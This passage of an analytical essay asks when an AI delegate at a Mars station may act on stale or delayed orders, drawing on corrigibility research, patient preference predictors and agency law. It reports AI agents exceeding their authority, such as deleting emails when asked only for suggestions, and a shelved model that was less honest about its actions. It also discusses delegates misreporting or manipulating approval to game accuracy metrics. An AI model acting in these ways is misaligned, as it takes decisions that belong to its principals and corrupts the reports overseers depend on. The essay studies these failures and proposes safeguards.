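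Designers could build obedience in separately instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in an adapted version of the game Garber and colleagues use, a small set of built-in goals can guarantee that an agent accepts correction. Someone would still have to decide which late orders a delegate should obey.

### Four rules for the pump

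| Rule | Wrong guess | Failing pump | Dismantled pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | Promises the pump, as it should | Gives away the spare as the station's own pump fails | Leaves the other crew without a pump |
| Obey stop orders, re-check go orders | Promises the pump after finding no change | Keeps the spare | Leaves the other crew without a pump |
| Attach conditions and expiry times | Promises the pump if the order is still valid | Keeps the spare if a condition covers the fault | Depends on whether the director allowed for an earlier promise |
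| Hold and report | Promises the pump, but at least 40 minutes late | Keeps the spare reserved until the director answers | Makes the other crew wait without a pump |

The rule *always obey* leaves the delegate no excuse for disobeying, and a director who knows the rule can allow for it when writing orders. But the rule fails in both cases where the order is stale.

*Obey stop orders, re-check go orders* relies on the fact that stopping usually keeps more options open than going ahead, and it preserves the hard-coded stop that solved the problem in Carey's example. However, "keep the pump" is a stop order, and by minute 40 it is the dangerous order. Carey and Everitt later included this problem in their requirements for AI systems that accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises these as requiring a system to shut down when asked and to ensure that shutting down does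 no harm. For a rover, engineers could define "stop" as driving to the nearest level ground. The pump decision has no equivalent safe option, because either choice may leave someone without a pump.

Re-checking also takes time. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes AI agents that had to click on a moving balloon. When the balloon moved slowly, an agent that kept to its original click succeeded every time, while one that started again from a newer image always missed because the balloon had moved before it was ready to click. At twice the speed, both failed. Starting again worked reliably only when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. The delegate can re-check the station's pump with a sensor in seconds, but re-checking with the director takes at least 40 minutes and helps only if the situation changes little in that time.

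The director can do part of the work by attaching conditions and expiry times to orders. An order might read: "Promise the pump if ours has run without a fault for the past hour. This order lapses at minute 60." *Integrated Planning for Telepresence With Time Delays* (Johnston and Rabe, 2009) describes NASA software that could help with such orders. It reasons about the situation at both ends of the delay so that a supervisor can "work ahead" of a distant robot.

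Orders that will arrive late should also rely less on precise details. *Wait a Second! How Delays Disrupt Optimal Policies* (Dumnich and Wolfe, 2025) proves this for a simple game in which a player shoots at a moving target. One weapon always wins at close range but does nothing otherwise, while a weaker one does some damage at any distance. The powerful weapon is best when the player sees a healthy target directly in front of them. But if that information is one step old, there is only a one-in-three chance that the target is still there, and the weaker weapon is better. Similarly, the order "make sure both crews have a working pump" would still make sense after more changes than "give them the spare" would.

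However, nobody can write conditions for events they haven't imagined, and broad orders leave more to the delegate's judgment. Expiry times are also risky for stop orders. If "keep the pump" lapses at minute 60, the delegate might promise the pump to someone else. When an order lapses, the delegate should return to a holding action rather than regain full discretion.

*Hold and report* works best for the failing pump, because the spare can stay on the shelf until minute 70 or later. After the wrong guess, holding delays a good order. With the dismantled pump, holding may be as harmful as obeying. News from minute 25 reaches Earth at minute 45, so the director's reply could arrive at minute 65. If the other crew can manage until then, the delegate should hold. If not, it might let them run the spare as a temporary loan, which departs from the order but lets the director decide what happens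 next.

The best approach is probably for the delegate to obey by default, with conditions for situations the director can foresee, and to hold when an order conflicts with newer facts. It should act against an order only if a person or an instrument can confirm a recent change, and both obeying and holding would cause serious harm. Its prediction of what the director would decide is not enough. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which considers when AI agents should override people's instructions, also proposes matching an agent's freedom to disobey to its level of autonomy. The director could therefore allow the exception for equipment but not for promises.

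### Nicholas Trist and the treaty with Mexico

In 1847, during the Mexican-American War, President James Polk sent the diplomat Nicholas Trist to negotiate peace. In early October Polk recalled him, partly because he thought that keeping an envoy in Mexico made the United States look too eager for peace. The order took about six weeks to arrive. By then, American troops had captured Mexico City, and a Mexican government willing to negotiate had taken office. Trist believed that Polk had acted without knowing this and that the chance of peace would soon pass. He stayed, explained why in a long letter, and signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo on 2 February 1848.

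Trist had treated the recall as out of date. The treaty largely met Polk's original instructions, and Polk accepted it and sent it to the Senate, which approved it with changes in March.

But this was ratification, which is weak evidence that Trist had predicted Polk correctly. Trist's letter reached Polk in January, before the treaty was signed, and made him furious. Polk knew Trist's reasons and still did not want him to negotiate. Once the treaty existed, Polk faced a different choice, because rejecting terms he had once authorised would have made it hard to get more money and troops from Congress.

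Trist's case shows that a principal can benefit when a deputy disobeys a late order. But people remember Trist because the treaty succeeded, so his case isn't evidence of how often this happens. Trist also risked his career, whereas an AI delegate has none to lose. Polk dismissed him, and he waited more than 20 years for the rest of his pay.

### Exceeding authority is a different failure

Until the director's instruction to keep the pump arrives at minute 40, a delegate with authority over the pump can promise it to someone in good faith, even if the delegate is wrong about what the director wants. After that, making the same promise exceeds its authority, unless the director has allowed for exceptions. This is true whether or not the director would approve of the promise.

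| | Director would agree | Director would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate has authority to promise the pump | Correct decision | Honest misprediction |
| Delegate has no such authority | Exceeds its authority | Exceeds its authority and mispredicts |

Better predictions reduce mismatches with the person's real instruction, but a delegate can still exceed its authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating actions the user never approved as a problem of authorisation rather than capability.

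This problem affected a major release planned for 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the October release because internal testing raised safety concerns. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was worse than its predecessor at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks and at being honest about what it had done. It sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI found these faults before release, so they show what a capable model can do, not how often users encountered such behavior.

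In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran four models under various settings, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. In a typical case, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some. The rate was about the same whether the models reasoned a little or a lot (19.3% and 19.1%). It did not differ significantly between actions that caused direct harm and those that didn't.

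The tasks put agents under different kinds of pressure, including an expired instruction that still seemed to apply. In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when outsiders planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues chose situations that tempt agents to overstep and limited each run to about five minutes, so the 19.2% rate is not an estimate for a station.

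Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not be the cause, since more cautious agents may ask more often. If asking does help, a delegate on Mars would lose that benefit whenever the deadline came before the answer. The station could instead use software to block any promise the director hasn't authorised, whatever the delegate predicts.

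The delegate would also undermine the rule of holding and reporting if it lied about what it had done. If it reported that it had reserved the pump when it had actually promised it, the director's next order would be based on a false account, however quickly it arrived. Software outside the delegate's control could record its predictions, its messages to other crews and the arrival time of each order, and send that record to Earth with the delegate's report.

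## Whether a predicted preference can replace an actual one

A delegate could stay within its authority, report honestly and predict the director's choice correctly every time. Something might still be missing, because the director would not have made any of those choices. The case for letting such a delegate decide rests on three claims:

1. Respecting people means acting as they would choose.
2. When a person cannot answer in time, the delegate knows best what they would choose.
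3. Whoever knows best what a person would choose should decide for them.

The most developed debate about these claims is in medicine, where ethicists have argued for nearly 20 years about software that would predict which treatments patients would choose if they could still decide.

### Software that predicts what patients want

The idea goes back to 2007, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, and the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it in 2014. They proposed a large survey that would ask people about their background, values and experience of illness, and which treatments they would want in various imagined conditions. A *patient preference predictor* would use correlations in the answers to estimate what a particular patient would want. It would refine the average-answer baseline by using a different average for each kind of patient.

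In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a preference predictor for individual patients. It would be a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaires and perhaps social media posts. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how certain the patient would be. This is close to a delegate, except that relatives and doctors would normally still decide, using the prediction as one piece of evidence.

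### Whether respect means getting the choice right

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, tests the first claim with a case that, he stresses, nobody recommends. A patient has left written instructions refusing extensive palliative care in exactly the circumstances they are now in. The hospital calculates that people with the patient's characteristics have a 99.94% chance of preferring such care, concludes that the patient was mistaken about their own wishes, and provides the care. The patient seems to have a serious complaint, even though people are sometimes wrong about what they want and strong enough statistics would make the hospital more likely than the patient's own document to get the choice right.

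Sharadin compares this to a well-known legal puzzle. A blue bus hits a car, and one company runs 99% of the blue buses in town. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the other company. The statistics outweigh the testimony, but most American courts would not find the first company liable without some evidence tying it to this particular bus, and legal scholars generally think 99.9% would not be enough either.

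Sharadin offers two explanations for why merely statistical evidence of a person's preferences seems objectionable. The first is that it violates autonomy by treating those preferences as if belonging to a group had determined them. The second is that it only sounds disrespectful. For example, a guest might bring wine because the host listens to public radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine. The guest isn't claiming that the radio formed the host's taste. Sharadin leans towards the second explanation, but concludes only that anyone troubled by such evidence in court should also be troubled by it in hospital.

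The palliative care case may have less to do with statistics than this suggests. The patient had answered the question, and the hospital replaced their answer with its own prediction. The patient could make the same complaint if the hospital had used an equally accurate model of them alone, trained on a lifetime of letters. The case is a reason not to let a delegate override a real order because it is sure the director would want something else. It is a much weaker reason not to let a delegate act when the director has given no answer.

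The philosopher Stephen John raises another objection. In the strong form that Earp and colleagues describe, it holds that a decision made for someone should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the person took into account or would have. A predictor that relies on age and education fails this test, which the personalised version was meant to pass.

However, personal data can support predictions on grounds the person would reject. Suppose the logs show that the director refuses more requests late in the afternoon. A delegate might learn this pattern and refuse to lend the pump because it is five o'clock where the director lives. The prediction could be accurate and based entirely on the director's own record, but the director would be unlikely to accept the hour as a reason. Testers could look for such patterns by changing only the time in a practice case and checking whether the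 prediction changes.

Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands so much of relatives. A daughter who correctly reports her father's wish does not disrespect him just because she never learned his reasons. This reply is convincing when the father told her what he wanted, but less so when she inferred it from something he would consider irrelevant.

People may also care about how their preferences are predicted. Earp and colleagues discuss the philosopher Jakob Mainz's point that a patient might, for example, object to anyone inferring their treatment preferences from their demographic group. They propose making the predictor voluntary and letting people choose its sources. Choosing sources is easier for a director than for most patients, because the director can inspect and change them at any time.

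Even supporters of the personalised predictor do not accept the first claim literally. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) agree that the predictor should aim at a person's deeper values rather than the choice they would actually make. If a morbid fear of needles would have led a patient to refuse an injected drug, doctors shouldn't withhold the drug for that reason. This is sensible, but it allows a prediction to override the person's own choice. Someone would have to decide whether the director's habit of dropping planned work to pursue surprises is a weakness, like the fear of needles, or part of what makes them a good director.

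### Whether the delegate knows best

Relatives guess patients' choices correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so a predictor could improve on them without being very accurate. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working prototype of such a predictor, built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, one on data that hospital records would probably contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether participants would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped better than the participants' partners did, and the most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time.

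The prototype's lead over the participants' partners is better evidence than its accuracy percentage, which depends on how many participants gave the more common answer. But the test covered only one yes-or-no question. Earp and colleagues point out that two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that language models could do this work soon. The prototype used other machine-learning methods, so its results don't show whether that doubt was justified.

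A language model scored similarly in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* The researchers generated 50 artificial patients from the answers of people with a history of cancer. Each patient chose between two treatments 48 times, weighing survival, health and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that accuracy of about 70% came from data in which preferences were very similar. It was still unclear whether such models could predict how individuals differ, as a delegate would have to.

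Earp and colleagues are also hopeful about the interview-based models from Park's team, suggesting that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the 85% figure is the models' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants gave the same answers when retested. The models' actual accuracy was below 70%.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalised predictor of patient preferences is useless whether or not it is accurate. If the patient's records show what they would want, people can read the records. Otherwise, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, but its answer still looks personal. Training also removes context, such as whether a remark was a joke or ten years old. Marchegiani proposes software that searches the records for relevant statements and shows them word for word,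 with their dates and sources, so that relatives and doctors can weigh them.

This would suit a station with a crew. Before minute 15, the software could find three remarks the director had made about lending equipment, and the crew could judge how far they applied to the only spare pump. However, the argument does not cover cases where the evidence is scattered. Park's team collected interviews that gave grounds for inferring many answers people had never stated outright. A model may be able to combine 200 minor decisions that no one has time to read. The argument also does not cover a station without a crew, where nobody is there to read the director's remarks.

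The second claim is therefore empirical, and it may be true of only some decisions. A delegate could have better information about the director's scheduling habits than anyone on Mars, while the crew member who helped negotiate the last equipment exchange knows more about the pump.

### Knowing what someone would choose is not permission

The third claim, which moves from knowledge to a right to decide, is the weakest step. Someone married for 40 years may know exactly how their spouse will vote, but that doesn't entitle them to cast the vote.

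In a 1973 essay, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. Suppose the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A buyer can't fairly demand it for $100 on Wednesday just because the owner would have agreed to that price on Monday. Dworkin allowed that imagining an agreement can draw attention to other reasons for thinking an arrangement fair, but those reasons then have to justify it, because no agreement took place.

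The point holds even when the imagined person knows everything relevant, unlike the owner in this example, who knew less on Monday than on Wednesday. Suppose the director would certainly have lent the pump, and the other crew takes it from the store without asking. The director has lost nothing they would have kept, but can still object that the pump was theirs to lend. If the other crew's lives were in danger, most people would excuse them because of the emergency, not because the director had given permission.

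Some choices only express a preference. If the director would want the drill serviced before the camera, anyone who predicts this correctly can produce the result the director wants. Other choices change what people owe each other. The other crew may not take the pump until the director says yes, and a promise from the director gives them a claim they did not have before. Correctly predicting that the director would agree or promise does not create the permission or the claim.

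| Decision | What a correct prediction provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the schedule | The order of work the director wants | Hardly anything, since the director can change it later |
| Send the rover to the plume | The director's view of whether the sample is worth the power | The director's own decision on how to use the station's resources |
| Promise the pump | The knowledge that the director would be willing to promise it | The promise |

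If the director has authorised the delegate to lend equipment, a promise within the limits of that authorisation commits the director even when the delegate has mispredicted what the director wants. Without authorisation, the director has made no promise, however accurate the prediction. Relying on authorisation is also fairer to the other crew, who can check a written authorisation before minute 15 but can't check whether the delegate's prediction is correct.

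Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, gives a similar account of digital stand-ins. A proxy's standing depends on mutual consent and on other people recognising the arrangement, and has limits. If Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, John's vote counts as Bill's, but Bill isn't responsible for a fight John starts there. Within the limits, the person represented is responsible for what the proxy does, even when the proxy had to guess what they would want. Sweeney considers this responsibility especially risky with avatars, because people could become responsible for acts they would never have performed. A director therefore has good reason to authorise a delegate only for decisions where they could accept its mistakes as their own.

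A delegate without authority to promise the pump could still send the other crew a forecast: "The director has not seen your request. I put the chance that they will agree at 90%, and you should have their answer within the hour." If the forecast is well calibrated, the crew can use it to choose a repair plan. The main difference from a promise is that the crew bears the risk. If the director refuses, they have no grievance over an honest forecast, as they would over a broken promise.

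*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes Maya, an imaginary team leader whose AI double answers messages and commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. A recipient has different grounds for relying on a message that Maya signs, one labelled as coming from her double, and one that the double drafts and Maya approves. The better the double imitates her, the more easily people mistake its messages for her own commitments. A delegate that writes in the director's style has the same problem, so each of its messages should state who made the decision.

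People can also start to treat an accurate predictor as having authority that no one gave it. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a predictor worked as well as its supporters hope, relatives and doctors might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it. At a station, a crew that had seen the delegate match the director's decisions 50 times might stop asking whether the delegate had permission to make the next one.

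### A principal who will soon answer

Doctors predict a patient's preferences because the patient can't decide and may never be able to again. The director is competent, still has the right to decide, and will usually answer within the hour. This makes a delegate much easier to test than a patient preference predictor, but harder to justify using.

Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can fully verify a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would want. There may be no record of what the patient thought, and nobody can ask them now. The patient may die, or may recover and give a different answer from the one they would have given before, because the illness has changed them. The best substitute is to test predictors on competent people who imagine being ill. The station can ask the director about the real case an hour later, so the only remaining difficulty is that the director may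 answer differently after hearing what the delegate did.

If the director can answer before the deadline, there is little excuse for substituting a prediction. It would replace a real decision, and even perfect accuracy would not justify that. A prediction about a patient who will never answer may replace nothing. The case for prediction is also stronger when the deadline comes before the director can answer. The plume will have faded before the director hears of it, so doing nothing doesn't return the decision to them. They lose the chance to decide either way, but the delegate can at least make the outcome resemble what they would have wanted.

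The director can also give actual consent in advance for named kinds of decision, and narrow it after reading each day's report. Patients can leave instructions too, but most never do, and those who do can't revise them after losing capacity. The director's position is closer to a patient's during solar conjunction, when the director can't answer for a week or more. Even then, everyone knows roughly when contact will return, so a holding action only has to last until that time.

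### The director may have changed their mind

A delegate's knowledge of the director's preferences may be much older than its knowledge of their circumstances, which may be 20 minutes old. Suppose that six months ago the director answered a practice question by refusing to lend the spare pump to the neighbouring crew. Since then, that crew has rescued the station's rover, and the director would now gladly lend it the pump. Nobody has asked again, so the old refusal is still the best evidence in the delegate's records.

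*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life care in which most patients' preferences remained stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. A predictor that was right about every patient when it was trained would gradually become wrong about many of them. Its stated confidence might not fall, because its data would not show the changes. A healthy director's preferences about rovers and pumps may be more or less stable than sick people's preferences about resuscitation, so each station would have to measure how stable its own director's preferences are.

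The station can check whether the director's preferences have changed by continuing to ask questions. Each month the director could answer 20 practice questions, including some old ones, and a 40-minute round trip would make no difference. One changed answer proves little, because people's answers vary anyway. If a director always had a 20% chance of agreeing to lend the pump, and the station asked twice, a week or two apart, the director would say yes both times only once in 25. Two new answers that agree with each other and contradict the old one are therefore reasonable evidence of a real change. The delegate should also date the evidence for each prediction and lower its confidence as that evidence ages. If it has no recent evidence about lending equipment, it should treat the request for the pump as unfamiliar.

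### Accepting what is already done

When the delegate sent the rover at minute 0, it had to decide whether a sample was worth the power. By the time the director hears of the trip, the power is gone and the sample may be in the rover, so the director faces a different question. A director who would have refused the trip can now accept it without inconsistency, much as President Polk accepted a treaty from an envoy he had recalled.

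Hearing the decision can also change what the director wants. In *Predicting and Preferring*, Sharadin cites research in which exposure to something makes people like it more, and argues that being told you prefer something is somewhat likely to make you prefer it. This effect may have contributed to the reversals in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, where some people chose one treatment and then agreed with an AI agent that recommended the opposite.

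If the station counts acceptance as accuracy, it may choose a delegate for its persuasiveness. Suppose version A matches the director's independent choice in 80% of cases and the director accepts its choice in 85%, while the figures for version B are 70% and 90%. A station that measured only acceptance would keep version B. Sharadin raises this problem in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, his reply to Earp and colleagues. He gives "post-hoc approval of choice" as an example of what such a system might be built to increase, and warns that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions can earn the same reward by making people easier to predict. A model that learns once from fixed records has no such incentive, because it cannot alter them. The incentive appears when developers retrain the model, or choose between versions,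 using answers that its own predictions have influenced.

The remedy is a *blind-answer check*, in which the director answers before learning what the delegate did:

1. The station sends the director the facts and options as they stood when the delegate decided. It sends the delegate's choice at the same time, in a locked file.
2. Software on Earth shows the director the facts and options and records their answer.
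3. The software then opens the file, and the director can accept the decision, reverse it or limit the damage.
4. The station scores and retrains the delegate only on the answer from step 2. It stores any later acceptance separately.

Both files arrive at minute 20. If the director takes 15 minutes to answer, they learn where the rover is at minute 35. The check therefore adds no signal time, and a colleague on Earth can open the file at minute 20 and interrupt if anything looks dangerous. Interrupted cases would not count as blind, which leaves a gap in the evidence because they would often be the most serious ones.

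The director may easily learn what the delegate chose before answering, either from a hint in the summary or from the other crew calling to thank them for the pump. A blind answer, given without that knowledge, is also not always the wiser one. A director who would have refused the trip may learn from the sample that such trips are worth making. To find out whether the director's view has really changed, the station can look at their blind answer the next time a plume appears. If it has, they will choose to send the rover before hearing that it has gone, but if they had only accepted the first trip because it was already done, they will probably refuse again.

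### Learning from its own decisions

The station's log records every decision the delegate makes, which makes it an obvious source of data for the next version. In an example by Bonagiri and colleagues, Maya's double predicts that she prefers conciliatory language and rewrites her replies to match. The rewritten replies change how her colleagues see her and how later training data represent her.

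Suppose the director approves 60% of unplanned trips, for reasons that aren't in the log. A delegate that always makes the more likely choice will approve all of them, including the 40% the director would reject.

| Season | Share of decisions the delegate makes | Approvals in that season's log |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delegate | None | 60% |
| First | Half | 80% |
| Second | Nine in ten | 96% |

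If each version of the delegate learns from the previous season's log without knowing who made each decision, its confidence that the director would approve a trip rises from 60% to 80% and then to 96%, even though the director's preferences haven't changed. The final figure is above the 90% threshold that applied when one mismatch in a hundred might lose the rover, so the delegate would now send the rover on trips it shouldn't.

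To prevent this, software outside the delegate's control should label each entry with who decided and which version of the delegate was running. The station should then train new versions only on decisions the director made personally, including blind answers. Orders that the delegate drafted and the director approved need a separate label, because a busy director may approve wording they would never have chosen. Bonagiri and colleagues likewise recommend logs that record where data came from, labels on a double's output, and a way to retire outdated models.

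Labels keep the delegate's decisions out of its training data, but they can't stop those decisions from influencing the director. After two seasons in which the rover went to almost every plume, the crew plans its work around these trips and the director starts to see them as normal. The director now approves 75% of them, up from 60%. A blind-answer check would not reveal the influence because the director really does hold the new view, and the delegate's measured fidelity would even improve.

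Such a change need not be bad. Sharadin accepts some influences on what people want, and gives the example of someone who comes to like coriander after moving to Mexico City. He considers it wrong to change someone's preferences in order to make a model more accurate. A director could reasonably learn from a delegate's successes, as from a human deputy's. But the director's standards might also shift to match the delegate's early mistakes without anyone noticing.

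The station could notice this by keeping some decisions away from the delegate. The delegate might handle trips north of the station while the crew handles those to the south, and the director would answer blind practice questions about both. If approval rose from 60% to 75% for the north and stayed at 60% for the south, the delegate would be a likely cause. But with 40 practice questions about each area, a difference of that size could be chance, and new habits in the north might spread to the south. The station should therefore also keep the director's answers from before the delegate arrived. Once a year, the director should answer the same questions again, then look at the old answers and say which changes they meant to make.

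## Who may act for someone who cannot be reached

Even if the delegate has predicted the director's wishes correctly, the other crew needs to know whether it can hold the station to the promise of the pump. Merchants and shipowners had a similar problem for centuries, because their agents abroad made bargains when a reply from home would take weeks. Courts had to decide when such a bargain bound the person at home. Most of the rules come from England, the United States and other common-law countries. No court appears to have applied them to a model that predicts one person's choices, or to a deal on Mars. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registered a station keeps jurisdiction over it, so neighbouring stations should agree in advance whose law governs their dealings.

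### How an agent gets authority

*Actual authority* comes from what the principal has communicated to the agent through words or actions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains the rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. An agent may do what the principal named and what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. An agent who does not reasonably believe that the principal has consented has no actual authority.

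If the director tells a human deputy to "stay on good terms with the neighbours and lend them what we can spare," the deputy can lend a drill that nobody has used for a month, although the director never mentioned drills. Even if the director privately wanted to keep the drill, the loan is valid because the deputy's reading was reasonable. But the deputy could not reasonably read those words as permission to give away the only spare pump.

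A delegate that infers the director's wishes from 200 unrelated decisions may be more accurate than the deputy, but it has no actual authority to lend anything if the director has never indicated that it may.

*Apparent authority* comes from what the principal's words or conduct lead outsiders to believe. Suppose the director writes to the other crew, "Deal with my delegate about equipment," but privately forbids the delegate to promise the pump. If it promises the pump anyway, the director probably can't avoid the commitment by citing a limit the crew had no way of knowing about. Vollans notes in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that English law does not let outsiders rely on an agent's own claims about its authority. The crew therefore couldn't rely on a message in which the delegate announces its own powers.

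If a principal *ratifies* an unauthorised act, the law generally treats the act as authorised from the start. Conduct can be enough to ratify. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a case from Ceylon, a principal rejected goods that his agent had bought without authority. The agent later took delivery of some of them and shipped them to the principal, who dealt with them and accounted for them at the contract price. The court held that the principal had ratified the purchase. Likewise, a director who objects to the promise of the pump but keeps what the other crew gave in exchange may have accepted the whole deal. But ratification comes too late to help that crew choose a repair plan.

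### Ships' masters and agency of necessity

The closest legal precedent for a delegate is *agency of necessity*, which can give someone authority that the principal never granted when there is an emergency. It developed around ships' masters who ran out of money or got into trouble in foreign ports. A master worked for the shipowner and had no general power to make contracts for the cargo owners. In an emergency, though, the law let the master borrow against the cargo, or even sell it, on their behalf.

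The Court of Appeal's *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990) set out the conditions for a master to bind cargo owners to a salvage contract:

1. The ship needs the help.
2. The master cannot practicably contact the cargo owners or get their instructions.
3. The master acts in good faith in the interests of the cargo.
4. The particular contract is a reasonable one to make.

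The ship in that case, the *Choko Star*, ran aground in an Argentine river while carrying soya beans and sunflower seeds. Its master hired a salvage company, which refloated it. The company argued that any reasonable salvage contract bound the cargo owners, even if the master could easily have asked them first. The court held that the contract bound them only if the company could prove a true agency of necessity.

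The judges relied on an 1863 ruling that a master must try to consult the owner if he can reasonably expect "an answer within a time not inconvenient with reference to the circumstances". The 1863 court considered how far away the owner was, how fast and reliable the mail was, whether the cargo would spoil and how much money was involved. For a station, the equivalent test compares the deadline with *R* + *w*, the round trip plus the director's thinking time. When *R* is 40 minutes, the director can't answer a question with a 15-minute deadline. When Mars is closest, *R* is 6 minutes, and a director who needs five minutes to think could answer by minute 11. An emergency power over that decision would therefore exist only when the planets were too far apart for the director to answer in time.

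### Tomatoes, furs and wheat

In *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (Court of Appeal, 1920, reported 1921), a railway company had agreed to carry tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London. Bad weather held up the ship for three days, and a strike at Weymouth then delayed unloading. Some of the tomatoes had gone bad, so the company sold the whole load locally without asking the owner. The owner sued and won. The company could have contacted him when the ship reached port, so it did not count as his agent when it sold the tomatoes, even if the sale was sensible.

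A delegate could make the same mistake with seedlings that will last until evening. If it trades them away at minute 5, it acts without emergency authority, even if it accurately predicted the director's answer, because it had time to ask.

Being unable to ask someone isn't enough to justify acting for them either. LawTeacher's *An agency may arise by necessity* describes a First World War case in which dealers sold furs they were holding for a buyer they could not reach. The court found that the dealers had not acted in good faith, and that the sale wasn't necessary because the buyer was willing to wait and the furs were gaining value. The dealers could have kept the furs in storage while they waited.

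The law is more generous to people who only look after property. *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)*, decided by the House of Lords in 1981 and reported in 1982, concerned a ship that ran onto a reef in the South China Sea while carrying wheat. Salvors took about 15,400 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and paid to store it under cover, because it would otherwise have spoiled. The wheat's owner knew this and gave no instructions, then refused to pay $110,982 of the costs.

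The salvors won because, having the wheat in their care, they had a duty to protect it as a prudent owner would and a matching right to recover reasonable costs. They did not have to show that they couldn't reach the owner. Lord Diplock thought that condition might have applied if the warehouse had tried to claim directly from the owner, under a contract the salvors had made in the owner's name. According to Pardey (2012), the UK Supreme Court relied on the same duty of care in 2012 to compensate a shipowner in *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited*.

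Protecting someone's property therefore has a firmer legal basis than making a new commitment in their name. If the station's freezer failed while it held another crew's samples, the station could probably rent space elsewhere and charge that crew the cost. The station would need much clearer authority to promise the samples to someone else.

The act must also be for the owner's benefit in particular. In the High Court of Australia's *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), a ship taking flour to Singapore in 1942 had to turn back as Japanese forces advanced. The navy had banned use of the ship's radio, and an officer wrongly told the master that he could not send private messages from shore. The shipping company charged the flour's owner for the return voyage. The judges rejected the charge by four votes to one, because the master had turned back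 to save the ship and its cargo as a whole, not to preserve the flour.

### The owner's interests and the owner's choice

None of the four conditions requires the master to predict what the owner would choose. The owner's wishes still matter, because the master must ask for them when there is time, and the fur buyer's willingness to wait counted against the sale. But when the master cannot ask, the main legal test is whether the act was necessary and reasonable for the owner's property.

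A delegate built to imitate the director could therefore act in a way the doctrine does not support. Suppose the station's cold store fails at minute 0, its samples will thaw by minute 30, and the other crew offers freezer space at a fair price. The director dislikes that crew and would refuse. An imitating delegate would refuse too, although the doctrine could support a human deputy who accepted. If the director would instead have agreed to an excessive price, the delegate might predict that correctly and make a contract that fails the test of reasonableness.

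The doctrine also doesn't support any of the director's three original decisions. Reordering the schedule involves no outsider, the plume is a passing opportunity rather than property in danger, and promising the pump gives up the station's property for someone else's benefit.

Even in a real emergency, the other side can't easily check that the conditions hold. Vollans points out that an outsider can't usually know what attempts an agent has made to get instructions, so the doctrine doesn't give the immediate certainty it was meant to. Shipping eventually got a simpler rule. The judges in the *Choko Star* case noted that a 1989 international convention gave masters wide authority to make salvage contracts for cargo owners, but said it was not yet English law. Britain has since adopted it. A station can get the same certainty from a written grant of authority.

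### An AI delegate is legally a tool

A human deputy can be an agent in the legal sense, but an AI delegate almost certainly can't. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition, which requires one *person* to agree to act on another's behalf and under their control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems don't qualify, although some scholars would treat them as "constructive agents" or apply more of agency law as systems become more autonomous.

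Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the *Restatement*, takes the consensus view in a 2026 article, which Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. In her view, an AI agent is an instrument that its developer makes and its user deploys, however independently it operates. It has no legal capacity and no assets. A human agent who claims authority they don't have may have to compensate the people they misled, but nobody can recover anything from an AI delegate.

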